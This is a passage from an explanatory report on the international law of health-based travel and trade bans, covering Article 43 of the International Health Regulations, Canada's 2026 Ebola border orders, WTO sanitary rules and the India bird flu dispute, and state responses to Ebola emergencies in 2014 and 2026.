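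Caroline Foster, an international lawyer in New Zealand, took a different view in a June 2020 post on the law blog EJIL: Talk!, *Justified Border Closures do not violate the International Health Regulations 2005*. The drafting history somewhat supports a more permissive reading. An early draft required states to give "scientific justifications", but negotiators changed this to a "public health rationale" with relevant scientific information. Habibi and colleagues concede that the change may have been meant to lower the burden of proof. They still prefer to tie the rationale to the scientific criteria, because otherwise almost any stated reason would be enough.

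State practice could also support the permissive side. Virtually every country adopted travel measures during COVID-19, and under the Vienna Convention the way parties apply a treaty can affect its meaning. But the practice must show that the parties agree on an interpretation, and widespread breach does not show this. The Stellenbosch group found that most states followed Article 43 most of the time and that others usually disapproved of those that did not. However, it drew mainly on H1N1 and the West African Ebola epidemic, and its finding is harder to maintain after 2020.

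The two sides may disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The *Lancet* article concerned early restrictions aimed at China, whereas by June the outbreak was a pandemic and many countries had closed their borders to nearly everyone. An early ban on one country and a later general closure need separate assessments, each based on the evidence available at the time. Article 43 makes the legality of such restrictions depend on how well they work, which is a question for epidemiologists.

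### What can an affected state do about a ban?

Under Article 56, states that disagree about the Regulations must first try to settle the dispute by negotiation, mediation or another peaceful method of their choice. If that fails, they may agree to refer it to the Director-General, who must make every effort to settle it.

Two states can go to binding arbitration only if both have accepted it, either for all disputes under the Regulations or for a particular one. The tribunal would use the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, and its award would be final. States also keep any right they have under other treaties to take the dispute elsewhere. A dispute between a state and WHO goes to the Health Assembly. Travellers and airlines cannot use these procedures, though they may be able to sue in national courts.

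According to Habibi and colleagues, there was no public record as of 2020 of a state affected by additional health measures using any of these mechanisms. No later case over a travel ban seems to be on record either. Affected states have preferred political channels, such as the Ebola resolutions that the UN Security Council and the African Union adopted during the West African epidemic. This is understandable, because a government in the middle of an epidemic needs money, staff and supplies, often from the same countries that have closed their borders, and arbitration would probably outlast the ban.

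### Canada's measures of May 2026

Canada adopted two orders within two weeks of the Ebola declaration of 17 May 2026. Canada Gazette's *Minimizing the Risk of Exposure to Ebola Disease in Canada Order* (2026) contains the text of both orders and the government's reasons for them.

| | Immigration order, 27 May | Quarantine order, 29 May |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Foreign nationals abroad who had declared residence in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan | Anyone arriving who had been in those countries in the previous 21 days, including Canadian citizens |
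| Effect | Suspension of visas and travel authorisations; no decisions on new or pending applications | Health assessment on arrival, then 21 days of quarantine, or isolation for people with symptoms |
| Planned end | 28 August | 29 August |
| Exemptions | People already travelling; others case by case, for example those in urgent need of protection | Air crew, diplomats, medical workers, invited Ebola responders and some others, who had to monitor their own symptoms |

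The government put the "affected volumes" under the immigration order at 24,548, mostly visitor visas. More than 43,000 further applications were in process or expected, about 30,000 of them from refugees and other protected persons.

Canada had faced similar criticism before. In *Canada's Violation of International Law during the 2014–16 Ebola Outbreak*, Tejpar and Hoffman argued that the country's Ebola travel measures broke the Regulations because they went against the scientific evidence and WHO's recommendations. The new orders still need their own assessment, since the virus, the measures and the state of knowledge were different.

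Article 43 applies even though Canada rejected the 2024 amendments, because the older text contains the same conditions. Narcity's *Canada implements stricter travel, immigration measures in response to Ebola crisis* quotes a Canadian immigration official who insisted that the visa suspension was "definitely not a ban" but a temporary pause. The label makes no legal difference, since the order's stated purpose was to keep Ebola out and its effect was to stop people from travelling. Both orders also went beyond WHO's 22 May advice to distant states.

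**Do the orders protect at least as well as WHO's advice?** Canada expected them to make an imported case less likely and to give hospitals time to prepare. That is plausible, but it depends on how travellers react. Hoffman warned that bans may encourage illegal routes, according to *GSL Researchers Provide Expert Commentary on Ebola Outbreak*, a news item from the Global Strategy Lab, the research group he founded. The quarantine order also relied on travellers to disclose where they had been, and three weeks' confinement gives them a reason to lie. If enough people avoided the checks, the orders could protect less well than the system they replaced.

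Canada's case is weakest on whether there was a milder alternative. Before the orders, border officials asked arriving travellers about symptoms, exposure and recent stays in the three countries, and sent possible cases to a quarantine officer. Canada argued that assessing people case by case took too long and was not "operationally sustainable" with summer traffic and the football World Cup approaching.

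Later figures make this harder to accept. The government reported in Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Minimizing the Risk of Exposure to Ebola Disease in Canada Order* (2026) that quarantine officers had screened 1,486 travellers by 16 July, none of whom had symptoms or probable exposure. If the count began when the quarantine order took effect, that is about thirty people a day for the whole country. The visa suspension presumably kept the number down, and Canada could not have known the result in May, so the figure does not prove that the original decision was unreasonable, though it does matter for the later review.

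The quarantine order still required an individual health assessment of each traveller, but officials could no longer let low-risk people go home and monitor themselves. Canada accepted self-monitoring for the exempt groups, including medical workers, and people with Ebola generally do not infect others before they have symptoms. A rule that confined known contacts and monitored everyone else would have been less restrictive. Whether it would have protected Canada well enough depends on how reliably officials could identify contacts when many cases were going undetected.

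The immigration order is harder to defend because it was based on residence instead of recent travel. A resident of Uganda who had spent the previous two months in London could not use a Canadian visa, although the incubation period had long passed. A resident of Belgium who had just visited the outbreak area could still fly to Canada and go into quarantine. The order did not cover American citizens and permanent residents, even those living in Kampala, because they do not need a visa. The quarantine order's 21-day travel rule shows that a better-targeted criterion was available.

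Canada had real public health reasons for its border measures, although its own assessment put the risk to its population as low. It cited 101 confirmed and about 904 suspected cases in the DRC, confirmed spread to Uganda, the lack of a vaccine, a fatality rate of 30–40% and uncertainty about the outbreak's true size. It included South Sudan, which had no confirmed case, because of its border with the outbreak region and its weak health system. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada introduces temporary border measures* (2026) described the approach as precautionary and noted that no case of Ebola had ever been imported into Canada.

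A low probability can justify action if the consequences would be severe, and this was Canada's main argument. But the published reasons cite WHO's risk ratings without discussing its advice on entry restrictions. Canada may meet paragraph 2 if officials considered that advice elsewhere and had grounds to reject it, but not if they ignored it.

Canada's health minister called the World Cup the "key element" in her decision, according to Global News' *Are Ebola travel restrictions necessary?* (2026). A large event can affect the risk by increasing both arrivals and the strain on hospitals. But it does not relax the test, because the paragraph on mass gatherings makes clear that Article 43 can apply to such events. Canada also wanted to coordinate its measures with those of the United States. That could count as a health reason if travellers were likely to use one country to reach the other,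 but matching US measures for its own sake has little to do with the scientific criteria.

**Did Canada respect human rights?** It let citizens and permanent residents return, and it exempted people already on their way, partly to avoid stranding refugees in a third country. Treating American and other residents of the same city differently may conflict with the duty not to discriminate. For compulsory quarantine, Canada would also need evidence of an "imminent" risk. The order used that word to describe the harm if Ebola were to enter or spread, which is not evidence that the travellers in question posed an imminent risk.

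**Did Canada follow the procedure?** Canada's immigration order clearly counts as significant interference because it stops people from travelling on their visas. The 21-day quarantine very probably does too, since WHO counted compulsory quarantine that way during the West African epidemic. Canada promised to notify WHO in its reasons for the quarantine order, but not in those for the immigration order. Whether it followed the procedure depends on whether it sent WHO both notices, with the scientific information, within 48 hours.

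The quarantine order was well timed. It was set to expire just within the three-month limit, and the government replaced it on 28 August with a 30-day order. Canada Gazette's *Minimizing the Risk of Exposure to Ebola Disease in Canada Order, 2026* (2026) gives updated case numbers and reasons for the new order, but the reasons again omit WHO's advice against travel restrictions, which the review had to take into account. The new order also kept an entry ban that Canada had added in July for foreign nationals recently in the DRC. Canada argued in July that no reasonable alternative would achieve "a coordinated regional response". Under Article 43, the test is instead whether an alternative would achieve the appropriate level of health protection.

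On the Stellenbosch reading, the immigration order probably breached Article 43, mainly because it covered people who could not have been exposed. The quarantine order is harder to judge, and a tribunal that gave governments wide latitude in the first weeks of an outbreak might well uphold it.

A few days after Canada's Ebola travel restrictions took effect, WHO called on countries to lift such restrictions (Narcity, *WHO calls for travel restrictions on Ebola-affected countries to be lifted*, 2026). This was a general appeal, and it is unclear whether WHO also sent Canada a formal request under Article 43 to reconsider its orders. Canada could have kept the orders even after such a request.

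## Do trade rules limit health bans?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit health bans on goods quite strictly but hardly limit bans on people. These rules matter in a health emergency because Article 43 of the International Health Regulations (IHR) requires states' extra measures to respect their other international obligations. A WTO member can also take another member to a tribunal without that member's consent, whereas arbitration under the IHR needs the consent of both sides.

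### Which rules apply to which ban

| Ban | Main WTO rules |
|---|---|
| Poultry from a country with bird flu | SPS Agreement |
| All cargo from an outbreak country, for fear of infected ship crews | General goods rules (GATT Articles XI and XX(b)) |
| Travellers from an outbreak country | Services rules (GATS), if any |
| Flights from an outbreak country | Almost none; aviation treaties apply |

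The strictest rules are in the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (the SPS Agreement). It covers measures against pests and diseases that threaten animals or plants. It covers human health only where the danger comes from pests, from diseases carried by animals, plants or their products, or from contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms in food, drink or animal feed.

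A virus carried by a traveller does not fit that definition. The SPS Agreement does not apply when a country turns away residents of the DRC because of Ebola, but it does apply when the country turns away wild meat from the DRC for the same reason. One borderline case is a rule that makes passengers clean their boots to protect local cattle from disease, which is probably an SPS measure.

Other import bans come under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article XI forbids members from banning or limiting imports and exports except through duties, taxes or other charges. Article XX(b) excuses measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, as long as they do not discriminate unjustifiably or disguise protectionism. The same articles applied to export bans on medical supplies during COVID-19.

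The health exception can be fairly broad. In 2001 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals tribunal, upheld a French ban on asbestos that Canada had challenged. It held that a government may aim to stop a health risk altogether and may rely on a minority scientific opinion.

Travel also involves trade in services, as when a tourist stays in a foreign hotel or a consultant flies to a client abroad. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers both, but an annex lets governments regulate who enters their territory, provided they do not deprive other members of the benefits of a specific commitment. Another annex excludes air traffic rights, so flight suspensions mostly fall outside WTO law. If an entry ban did break a commitment, the government could invoke the health exception in GATS Article XIV(b), which is much like the GATT's and does not explicitly require a risk assessment.

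An affected state may also have little trade interest to defend. When Canada stopped processing visas for residents of Uganda in May 2026, much of the direct commercial loss presumably fell on Canadian hotels and universities. Any complaint by Uganda would have been mainly on behalf of Ugandans who sell services in Canada. Uganda would have had a stronger case if Canada had banned its own residents from holidaying there. No WTO tribunal seems to have ruled on a health-based entry ban.

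### What the SPS Agreement requires

The SPS Agreement lets each member choose its own level of protection, but the member must justify the measure it uses to reach that level. Article 43 of the Regulations does not settle whether states may choose their own level.

Article 2.2 requires a measure to be based on scientific principles and bars a member from maintaining it without sufficient scientific evidence. The Appellate Body has interpreted this to require a rational or objective relationship between the measure and the evidence. A government may rely on experts who hold a minority view, but their work must meet the standards of their field.

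**Risk assessment.** Article 5.1 requires the member to base its measure on a risk assessment. For an animal disease, the member must evaluate how likely the disease is to enter and spread in the country under the measures it might apply, and what the consequences would be. The results must reasonably support the measure, so showing that a disease is dangerous is not enough.

Under Article 5.6, a measure may not restrict trade more than required. It fails this test if another measure is reasonably available, would achieve the member's chosen level of protection and is significantly less restrictive to trade. Because the alternative must be "significantly" less restrictive, governments can keep a measure that restricts trade only slightly more.

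A WTO member may not discriminate arbitrarily between countries with similar conditions, or between foreign goods and its own. It must also adapt its measures to regional conditions, so that an outbreak in one province does not automatically block the whole country's exports.

Article 5.7 allows a member to adopt provisional measures based on the available information when scientific evidence is insufficient. The member must then seek the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. In a 2003 dispute over Japan's restrictions on American apples, the Appellate Body held that evidence is "insufficient" only if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. Scientific uncertainty alone is not enough. A government facing a new animal virus could probably rely on Article 5.7 in the first weeks, but less easily as studies came in.

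### Why WHO's advice has less legal weight than an animal health standard

A government can avoid most of the work of justifying a health measure by following an international standard. Under Article 3.2 of the SPS Agreement, a measure that conforms to such a standard is deemed necessary to protect health and presumed to comply with the Agreement and the GATT. Members must generally base their measures on international standards where these exist, but Article 3.3 lets them seek more protection if they can justify it scientifically.

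The agreement lists three sources of standards: the Codex Alimentarius Commission for food safety, the World Organisation for Animal Health (often called OIE in WTO documents) for animal diseases, and the International Plant Protection Convention for plant health. WHO is not on the list, although it runs Codex jointly with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. A committee of all WTO members can recognise standards from other bodies on matters the three do not cover, but there is no sign that it has recognised WHO's temporary recommendations.

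OIE standards do not bind states by themselves either. They have legal effect because the SPS Agreement refers to them, and a country that departs from them may have to justify doing so before a WTO panel, the tribunal that first hears a case. The Regulations contain no comparable presumption for states that follow WHO's advice.

WHO's advice can still serve as evidence in a trade dispute. Article 5.7 lists information from international organisations among the grounds for a provisional measure, and panels may consult such organisations on scientific questions. A panel could give WHO's opinion great weight, but following that opinion would not entitle a government to the presumption in Article 3.2.

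### India's bird flu ban

India tried to rely on the presumption in *India – Agricultural Products*, a dispute with the United States. In July 2011, India banned ten groups of products, including live birds, unprocessed poultry meat, eggs and live pigs, from any country reporting notifiable avian influenza. The ban applied to both the highly pathogenic form, which kills many of the birds it infects, and the low pathogenic form, which may cause no symptoms.

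That distinction was crucial for the United States, which reported only the mild form between 2004 and January 2014. India itself had reported 95 outbreaks of the severe form in poultry in the ten years to March 2013.

The relevant standard was a chapter of the OIE's Terrestrial Animal Health Code. It sets separate conditions for each product and distinguishes between the two forms of the disease. For several products, it allows trade with countries that have only the mild form. It also lets importers accept goods from a disease-free zone within an affected country.

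India argued that its ban conformed to the Code, so it did not need a risk assessment. The panel disagreed in October 2014. *Bird Flu, the OIE, and National Regulation* (Bown and Hillman, 2016) explains that the panel held that a measure "conforms" to a standard only if it matches the standard exactly. The United States therefore needed to prove only one discrepancy, and the panel found three. India had banned products that the Code did not cover, ignored the difference between the two forms, and banned imports from whole countries even where the exporter had set up zones.

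Once India had lost the presumption, it lost on nearly everything else. It had no risk assessment. An outbreak anywhere in the United States stopped imports from the entire country, while an outbreak in India stopped domestic trade only within ten kilometres. The panel's experts found no basis for India's claim that the mild form was absent from its territory, and Indian surveillance could not reliably detect that form. The panel also accepted the OIE Code as a less restrictive alternative that would give India the protection it wanted. Bown and Hillman broadly agreed with the result but compared the reasoning to a house of cards because so much of it rested on the first finding.

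In June 2015 the Appellate Body upheld almost all of the panel's findings but reversed one in part (WTO, *India*, 2015). The panel had presumed that a ban without a risk assessment also lacked a scientific basis. The Appellate Body held that a state can rebut this presumption, and that the panel should have considered India's arguments about fresh poultry meat and eggs from countries with the mild form of avian influenza. India still lost on those products because it had no risk assessment, but the Appellate Body could not decide whether the ban on them had a scientific basis.

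India had until 19 June 2016 to comply. Less than three weeks later, the United States asked for permission to impose $450 million in trade retaliation, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. Seeks Retaliation Vs. India In WTO Fight Over Avian Flu-Based*. The Office of the US Trade Representative later estimated the loss for 2016 at $478.1 million or more for a single product group. Bown and Hillman put actual American poultry exports to India at about $2 million a year or less. The American figure was a modelled estimate of the ban's effect on trade, in a market where India also charged tariffs of 30.9% to 111.2% on some poultry products.

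Swarajya's *No End to US Case Against India at WTO* reports that India changed its rules twice without satisfying the United States. One American objection was that India had not made any veterinary certificates available to exporters, though the OIE Code relies on them. India asked for a new panel to confirm that it now complied. Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. blocks India's request for compliance panel in poultry dispute* reports that the United States at first blocked the request. The compliance case and the arbitration over retaliation then continued in parallel into 2018. Neither seems to have ended in a published decision.

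The two governments settled in September 2023. In letters published by USTR (2023), India agreed to lower its tariffs on frozen turkey, on frozen duck for luxury hotels, and on cranberries and blueberries. The letters contain no promise about bird flu rules. The two governments notified the WTO of the settlement in March 2024. The first shipment of American turkey under the lower tariff left for India that November, according to USTR's *First Shipment of American Turkey Departs for India* (2024).

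### The pork bans of 2009

Exporters used diplomacy to deal with the pork bans that followed the 2009 outbreak of H1N1 influenza (swine flu). Ljunggren (2009), in *NAFTA nations vow to fight pork restrictions*, counted around 20 countries with import restrictions by 7 May, less than two weeks after WHO declared an emergency. WHO said that people could not catch the virus by eating pork. When it announced a pandemic on 11 June, it repeated that it did not recommend travel or trade restrictions, according to Global Farmer Network's *WTO protectionism report to feature swine flu bans*.

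The bans came under the SPS Agreement because they targeted a disease that animals or meat might carry. Article 43 of WHO's International Health Regulations also applied, because the Regulations count trade in goods as international traffic. WHO's advice gave exporters no legal presumption to rely on, but the OIE also declared the bans pointless and contrary to international standards, and its declaration would have been a better basis for a legal challenge.

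The importing countries had some grounds for caution at first, because the virus was new and had turned up in pigs on a farm in Alberta. A temporary ban on live pigs was easier to defend under Article 5.7 than a ban on processed pork, and both became harder to defend as evidence accumulated.

On 5 June, China notified the WTO of its bans, according to The Pig Site's *China Takes H1N1 Trade Related Measures* (2009). The committee that oversees the SPS Agreement discussed the bans later that month. WTO (2009) lists ten members that called them unjustified, including the United States, the EU, Brazil and Japan. Ukraine, Indonesia, China and Jordan replied that their measures were temporary and had ended or would end after further scientific review, according to Pig Progress' *Mexico complains about H1N1 pork bans* (2009).

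Canada also lobbied importing governments directly. By late June, El Salvador, Malaysia and Nicaragua had lifted their restrictions on its pork, but twelve countries had not, according to Manitoba Co-operator's *Canada Keeps Pushing On Pork Bans* (2009). China agreed in October to reopen its market to American pork. No WTO panel seems to have heard a case over the bans.

Diplomacy was much faster than the poultry litigation, but it did not produce a ruling that exporters could use in later disputes. The complaining countries were also large traders that could put pressure on importers in other ways. A poor country with few exports would have had less leverage.

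### How the two sets of rules fit together

Under Article 57 of the Regulations, states should interpret the Regulations and other international agreements as compatible, and the Regulations do not affect states' rights and obligations under those agreements. The SPS Agreement similarly preserves its members' rights under other treaties, including the right to use those treaties' dispute procedures.

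A WHO recommendation cannot excuse a breach of trade law. If WHO advised states to refuse certain goods, an importing country would still have to meet the SPS Agreement's tests or justify its ban under the GATT, though WHO's advice would probably help it do so.

The reverse case is less clear. A country whose import ban satisfies the SPS Agreement must probably still give WHO its reasons and review the ban, as Article 43 requires. The country might argue that Article 57 protects its right to keep the ban regardless, but the SPS Agreement probably settles only whether the ban is lawful under trade rules. Countries can usually comply with both sets of rules, in which case there is no conflict.

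A breach of trade law can also count against a state under Article 43, but a WTO panel decides only claims under WTO agreements. The panel could use the Regulations as context or WHO's advice as evidence, but it could not order a state to comply with Article 43.

### What a WTO ruling is worth now

The Appellate Body that decided the Indian case can no longer hear appeals. The United States blocked new appointments, partly because it thought the body had exceeded its powers. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needs for a case, and its last member's term ended in November 2020. There is no sign that it has resumed work since.

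A panel report does not become binding while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can leave a case unresolved indefinitely by appealing to a tribunal that has no members. India did this in 2022 after losing a dispute over its sugar subsidies. If the bird flu panel ruled against India today, India could do the same, and the United States would have no binding ruling to enforce.

Some members have agreed to use arbitration in place of the missing tribunal. They include the EU, China, Canada, Japan and Brazil, but not the United States or India. A panel report can still become binding if neither side appeals. The EU changed its law in 2021 so that it can retaliate against a country that blocks a case by appealing.

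Even with a working appeals tribunal, WTO disputes would be slow for a health emergency. The panel in the Indian case took more than two years from its establishment to its report, longer than the H1N1 emergency lasted. WTO remedies also generally don't cover past losses, so a country that lifts an unlawful ban before the ruling does not normally have to compensate exporters for lost sales.

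## What did states do during the Ebola emergencies?

In the West African epidemic of 2014–2016, at least 58 states restricted travellers more than WHO advised, and 43 of them refused entry to foreigners who had been in the affected countries. By early June 2026, three weeks after WHO declared the new Ebola emergency, at least seven governments had imposed entry bans, including the United States, which had kept its border open to travellers from the affected countries in 2014.

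### The closures of 2014

Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, declared the West African epidemic an emergency on 8 August 2014. As in 2026, WHO asked the affected countries to screen departing travellers and keep patients and their contacts from going abroad. It asked other states not to impose general bans on travel or trade. WHO did not recommend screening on arrival, but it asked countries that tried it to share what they learned.

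France accepted the recommendations the same day. It took the temperature of passengers on direct flights and ships from the affected countries and gave them leaflets on what to do if they fell ill within 21 days. *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) uses France as its example of full adoption, although the temperature checks went slightly beyond what WHO had asked for.

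Several African governments closed their borders within two weeks. Senegal shut its land border with Guinea on 21 August, and Kenya and South Africa stopped admitting most foreign travellers from Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in the same week.

Some richer countries acted in October, after a man who had flown from Liberia fell ill in Dallas and two of his nurses caught the disease. On 28 October, Australia stopped assessing visa applications from citizens of the affected countries. It also warned that it might cancel the visas of people outside Australia who had been in those countries in the previous 21 days. It later extended the restrictions to everyone who was not an Australian citizen or permanent resident. People could ask Australia to restore a cancelled visa if they proved they had not been in an affected country for 21 days and did not plan to visit one before travelling to Australia.

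Canada stopped processing visas for people from the affected countries three days after Australia did. Australia insisted that its policy was not a travel ban, and a Canadian official made a similar claim in 2026.

Some of the other measures made little medical sense. From February 2015, Afghanistan asked visa applicants for a doctor's certificate that they were free of Ebola. Rhymer and Speare point out that a test can come back negative until the third day of symptoms and that symptoms can take three weeks to appear, so a traveller could hold a valid certificate and still be infected. Iraq required a similar certificate but exempted holders of diplomatic passports.

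### How many states went beyond the advice?

Rhymer and Speare believed they were the first to try to count states' measures. Between 9 March and 8 April 2015, they searched online for the rules of all 196 states then bound by the International Health Regulations (IHR). They checked official websites first, then travel and news sites, and e-mailed embassies when they found nothing or the results conflicted. They found usable information for 187 states.

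| Treatment of foreigners arriving from countries with widespread Ebola | States | Share of 187 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry refused | 43 | 23.0% |
| Medical certificate required | 8 | 4.3% |
| Compulsory quarantine | 6 | 3.2% |
| Entry refused only to citizens of affected countries | 1 | 0.5% |
| No substantial restriction | 129 | 69.0% |

The first four rows add up to the 58 states, or 31.0%, that the study counts as exceeding or disregarding WHO's recommendations. The outside experts who reviewed WHO's performance in 2015 reported that nearly a quarter of member states had imposed travel bans and other measures that WHO had not called for.

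The true peak was probably higher than 58, because Rhymer and Speare collected their data seven months after the declaration, when the epidemic was declining and some governments had already relaxed their rules. Senegal, for example, had reopened its border with Guinea in January 2015 and is not among the 58. But the study did not check whether border officials enforced the rules, and some of its evidence is second-hand. For 11 of the 18 entry bans in WHO's African region, the main source was a travel website.

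The total also depends on what counts as going beyond the advice. Of the 144 states that let travellers in, 85 screened them on arrival, which WHO had not recommended. Adding those 85 to the 43 states with entry bans gives 128, or about two thirds of the sample. But WHO tolerated screening, which interferes with travel far less than a ban, so the lower figure of 58 is more useful.

Entry bans were most common in the Americas, where 15 of 35 states imposed them, and in Africa, where 18 of the 44 states with data did. Romania was the only one of the 53 members of WHO's European region to impose one. Many European countries had direct air links and long-standing ties with West Africa, so some of the countries with the most reason to expect an imported case did not ban entry.

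Rhymer and Speare counted departures from WHO's advice, which some of the 58 states might have been able to justify under Article 43. Their description of the entry bans as conflicting with the Regulations themselves therefore goes too far.

In its data, at least 38 states let travellers in and then had either officials or the travellers themselves monitor their health, which suggests that milder measures were available.

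### What the bans cost the affected countries

The epidemic caused 28,616 reported cases and 11,310 deaths by June 2016, according to *Ebola Virus Disease*, an article on isolation and quarantine practices. Nearly all were in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The three countries lost an estimated $2.2 billion in economic output in 2015. *Pacing Forward in the Face of Fragility*, a review of African responses to health emergencies, adds that investment, farm production and cross-border trade fell.

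Travel bans do not account for all of the $2.2 billion. The epidemic killed and disabled workers, frightened off customers and investors, and led the three governments to restrict movement themselves. Sierra Leone confined its whole population to their homes for three days in September 2014. The price of iron ore, a major export of Sierra Leone and Liberia, collapsed at about the same time.

The bans most plausibly did economic damage by reducing cross-border trade. *Pacing Forward in the Face of Fragility* says this trade shrank as restrictions on the movement of goods and services increased. Even the trade figures, however, combine closures by neighbours with closures by the three countries themselves. The bans surely made the losses worse, but the estimate does not show by how much.

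Restrictions also affected the medical response. On 18 September 2014, the UN Security Council called on states to lift general travel and border restrictions because they isolated the affected countries and undermined their efforts to fight the disease. This was a political judgement rather than a measurement, but restrictions can hinder a response because foreign doctors need to reach the outbreak and get home again, and protective equipment has to be brought in. Some airlines also stopped flying without a government order, so government bans were only part of the problem.

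Kazakhstan refused entry to citizens of the affected countries but admitted foreigners who had been working there. Although this spared aid workers, it was a poor way of sorting people by risk. The first patients in Italy and the United Kingdom were both health workers who had come back from Ebola treatment centres in Sierra Leone.

Fear of bans may have done harm even before governments imposed any. *Learning from Ebola Virus*, an essay on preventing future epidemics, claims that the three governments gave WHO falsely low case numbers for months to avoid travel and trade restrictions. The motive is plausible but hard to prove, because the three countries also had weak surveillance systems and could easily have missed cases. The essay also says that WHO's local representatives played down the outbreak too.

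### The emergency of 2019

WHO's advice was firmer in the next Ebola emergency, which it declared in July 2019 over an outbreak in the eastern DRC. Summarising the advice for European governments, WHO wrote that countries "should not close borders or place any restrictions on travel and trade". The restrictions it advised against explicitly included general quarantine of travellers from the DRC. Two weeks after the declaration, Rwanda closed its crossings with the Congolese city of Goma, then reopened them the same day.

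### The first bans of 2026

On 17 May 2026, WHO declared the emergency and issued interim advice that every country keep its borders open. The United States banned entry the next day, and Jordan and Bahrain followed on 19 May. WHO had saved time by declaring the emergency before the Emergency Committee met, but this meant that the first governments to close their borders had only interim advice when they acted. The formal temporary recommendations, issued on 22 May, did not change their policies, and the United States made its ban stricter that same day.

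The Straits Times' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*, a Reuters survey of 27 May, lists most of the early measures. The table adds later ones.

| Government | Start or announcement | Who or what it restricted | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 May | Foreign nationals who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days | 30-day orders, the latest until 10 December |
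| Jordan | 19 May | Travellers arriving from the DRC and Uganda | No end date reported |
| Bahrain | 19 May | Foreign travellers arriving from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan | 30 days |
| Bahamas | 26 May | Residents of the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan | 30 days |
| Thailand | 26 May | Arrivals from the DRC and Uganda: one airport only, then at least 21 days' quarantine | No end date reported |
| Canada | 27 May | Visas of residents of the three countries; quarantine for other recent visitors | Extended to 25 February 2027 |
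| United Arab Emirates | 6 June | Anyone travelling from the three countries, even through a third country; new visas for their nationals | No end date reported |
| Uganda | By 9 June | Direct flights, buses and boats to and from the DRC | 30 days |
| Uganda | 23 October | Transit by travellers who had been in the DRC | No end date reported |

Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, also imposed a ban by early June. Hundreds of Ugandan members of the Rotary service club had already paid for flights and visas to attend their annual convention in Taiwan, according to allAfrica's *Uganda: WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026).

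Most of these bans, like Canada's, covered South Sudan even though it had no confirmed case.

The American order at first exempted citizens, permanent residents, members of the armed forces and government staff serving abroad. It also let customs officers make further exceptions, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CDC order under Title 42 imposes entry restrictions on certain noncitizens* (2026). The Express Tribune's *US extends Ebola travel ban to Green Card holders* (2026) reported that CDC removed the exemption for permanent residents on 22 May, saying this was necessary to keep the virus out of the country.

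U.S. citizens could still come home through designated airports, where staff took their temperature and checked their travel history, and were then monitored for 21 days. The United States built this system because it had to let its citizens in. It chose not to use the system for permanent residents returning from the same places, although citizenship has no bearing on whether someone is infected.

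### Governments that kept their borders open

CDC (2026) rated the immediate risk to the American public as low when it announced the first order. The EU's Health Security Committee, in which national health officials coordinate their responses, also considered the risk to the EU population low, but on 22 May it said that member states did not even need to screen passengers arriving from the DRC and Uganda.

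CDC and the European committee therefore disagreed mainly about how to respond to an unlikely but frightening imported case, and less about how likely one was. CDC justified its measures partly by the severity of the disease. The European committee relied on the low probability of an imported case, and presumably on confidence that European hospitals could handle one.

Many governments tightened checks without refusing entry. India screened arrivals and urged its citizens to avoid non-essential travel to the three countries. Kenya stepped up screening and prepared isolation facilities at its borders, and the Cayman Islands introduced extra screening after a flight landed with two passengers who had recently been in the DRC. Mexico asked people arriving from the DRC to observe a 21-day quarantine. These measures were much closer to WHO's advice than the bans were, although Mexico's request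 went beyond it.

WHO does not seem to have published a count of the states that reported travel measures to it, and nobody seems to have repeated Rhymer and Speare's survey for 2026. Far fewer bans are known than the 43 of 2015, but that does not show that more states followed the advice, because journalists mostly report what large or well-connected countries do. Rhymer and Speare looked up every state individually and found bans in places such as Nauru and Saint Lucia.

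### The appeals to lift the bans

The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, objected within days. Its *Statement on United States (US) Travel Restrictions* (2026) accepted that every government has a sovereign duty to protect its people, but opposed broad travel bans as a main tool of outbreak control. Africa CDC argued that such bans damage economies, discourage governments from reporting openly, complicate aid work and push travellers onto unmonitored routes.

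Later in May, its director, Jean Kaseya, called the way Western countries treated African ones a disgrace and said that the restrictions affected millions of people whose countries had reported no cases, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Ostkongo* (2026). The United States was keeping its border closed to the region, but the same broadcast reported that the country had raised its Ebola aid to $112 million.

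In early June, Tedros appealed to countries with blanket restrictions to lift them. He said the restrictions disrupted supply chains and sometimes slowed the response, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sharp decline in number of suspected Ebola Bundibugyo virus cases*. He repeated the appeal in Kampala on 8 June, telling journalists that Uganda was reporting its cases openly and that the bans hurt its economy without doing much to stop the disease.

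Uganda had a good argument at that point. It had confirmed 19 infections, 14 of which its health ministry described as imported from the DRC or linked to caregivers, and only the first patient had died. Its government had also protested that international agencies were combining its figures with those of the DRC, which had hundreds of confirmed cases. It said the practice had driven away tourists and spread panic at home. Tedros conceded that the combined figures had caused confusion and said WHO had separated them.

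The protest about the figures worked, but the protest about the bans mostly did not. Africanews' *Africa CDC urges U.S. to lift Uganda Ebola travel restrictions* (2026) reported that in July Kaseya asked the United States to lift its restrictions on Uganda because the country had gone three weeks without a new case. His timing may have been a little optimistic, since the Emergency Committee later dated the period without new cases from 16 July, only days before he spoke, according to WHO. Uganda did contain its outbreak, which totalled 20 cases and two deaths, and declared it over in August, but the United States kept the ban.

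Tedros could only appeal to the governments that had imposed the bans. Africa CDC had no power over the bans either, and most of those governments were outside Africa.

It is hard to tell how much the 2026 bans slowed the response in the DRC. Tedros blamed them for disrupting supplies, but WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) named insecurity as the greatest obstacle after six months. By then, health workers had suffered dozens of attacks. The bans probably made the operation somewhat harder, but lifting them would not have solved its main problems.

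### Uganda's own restrictions

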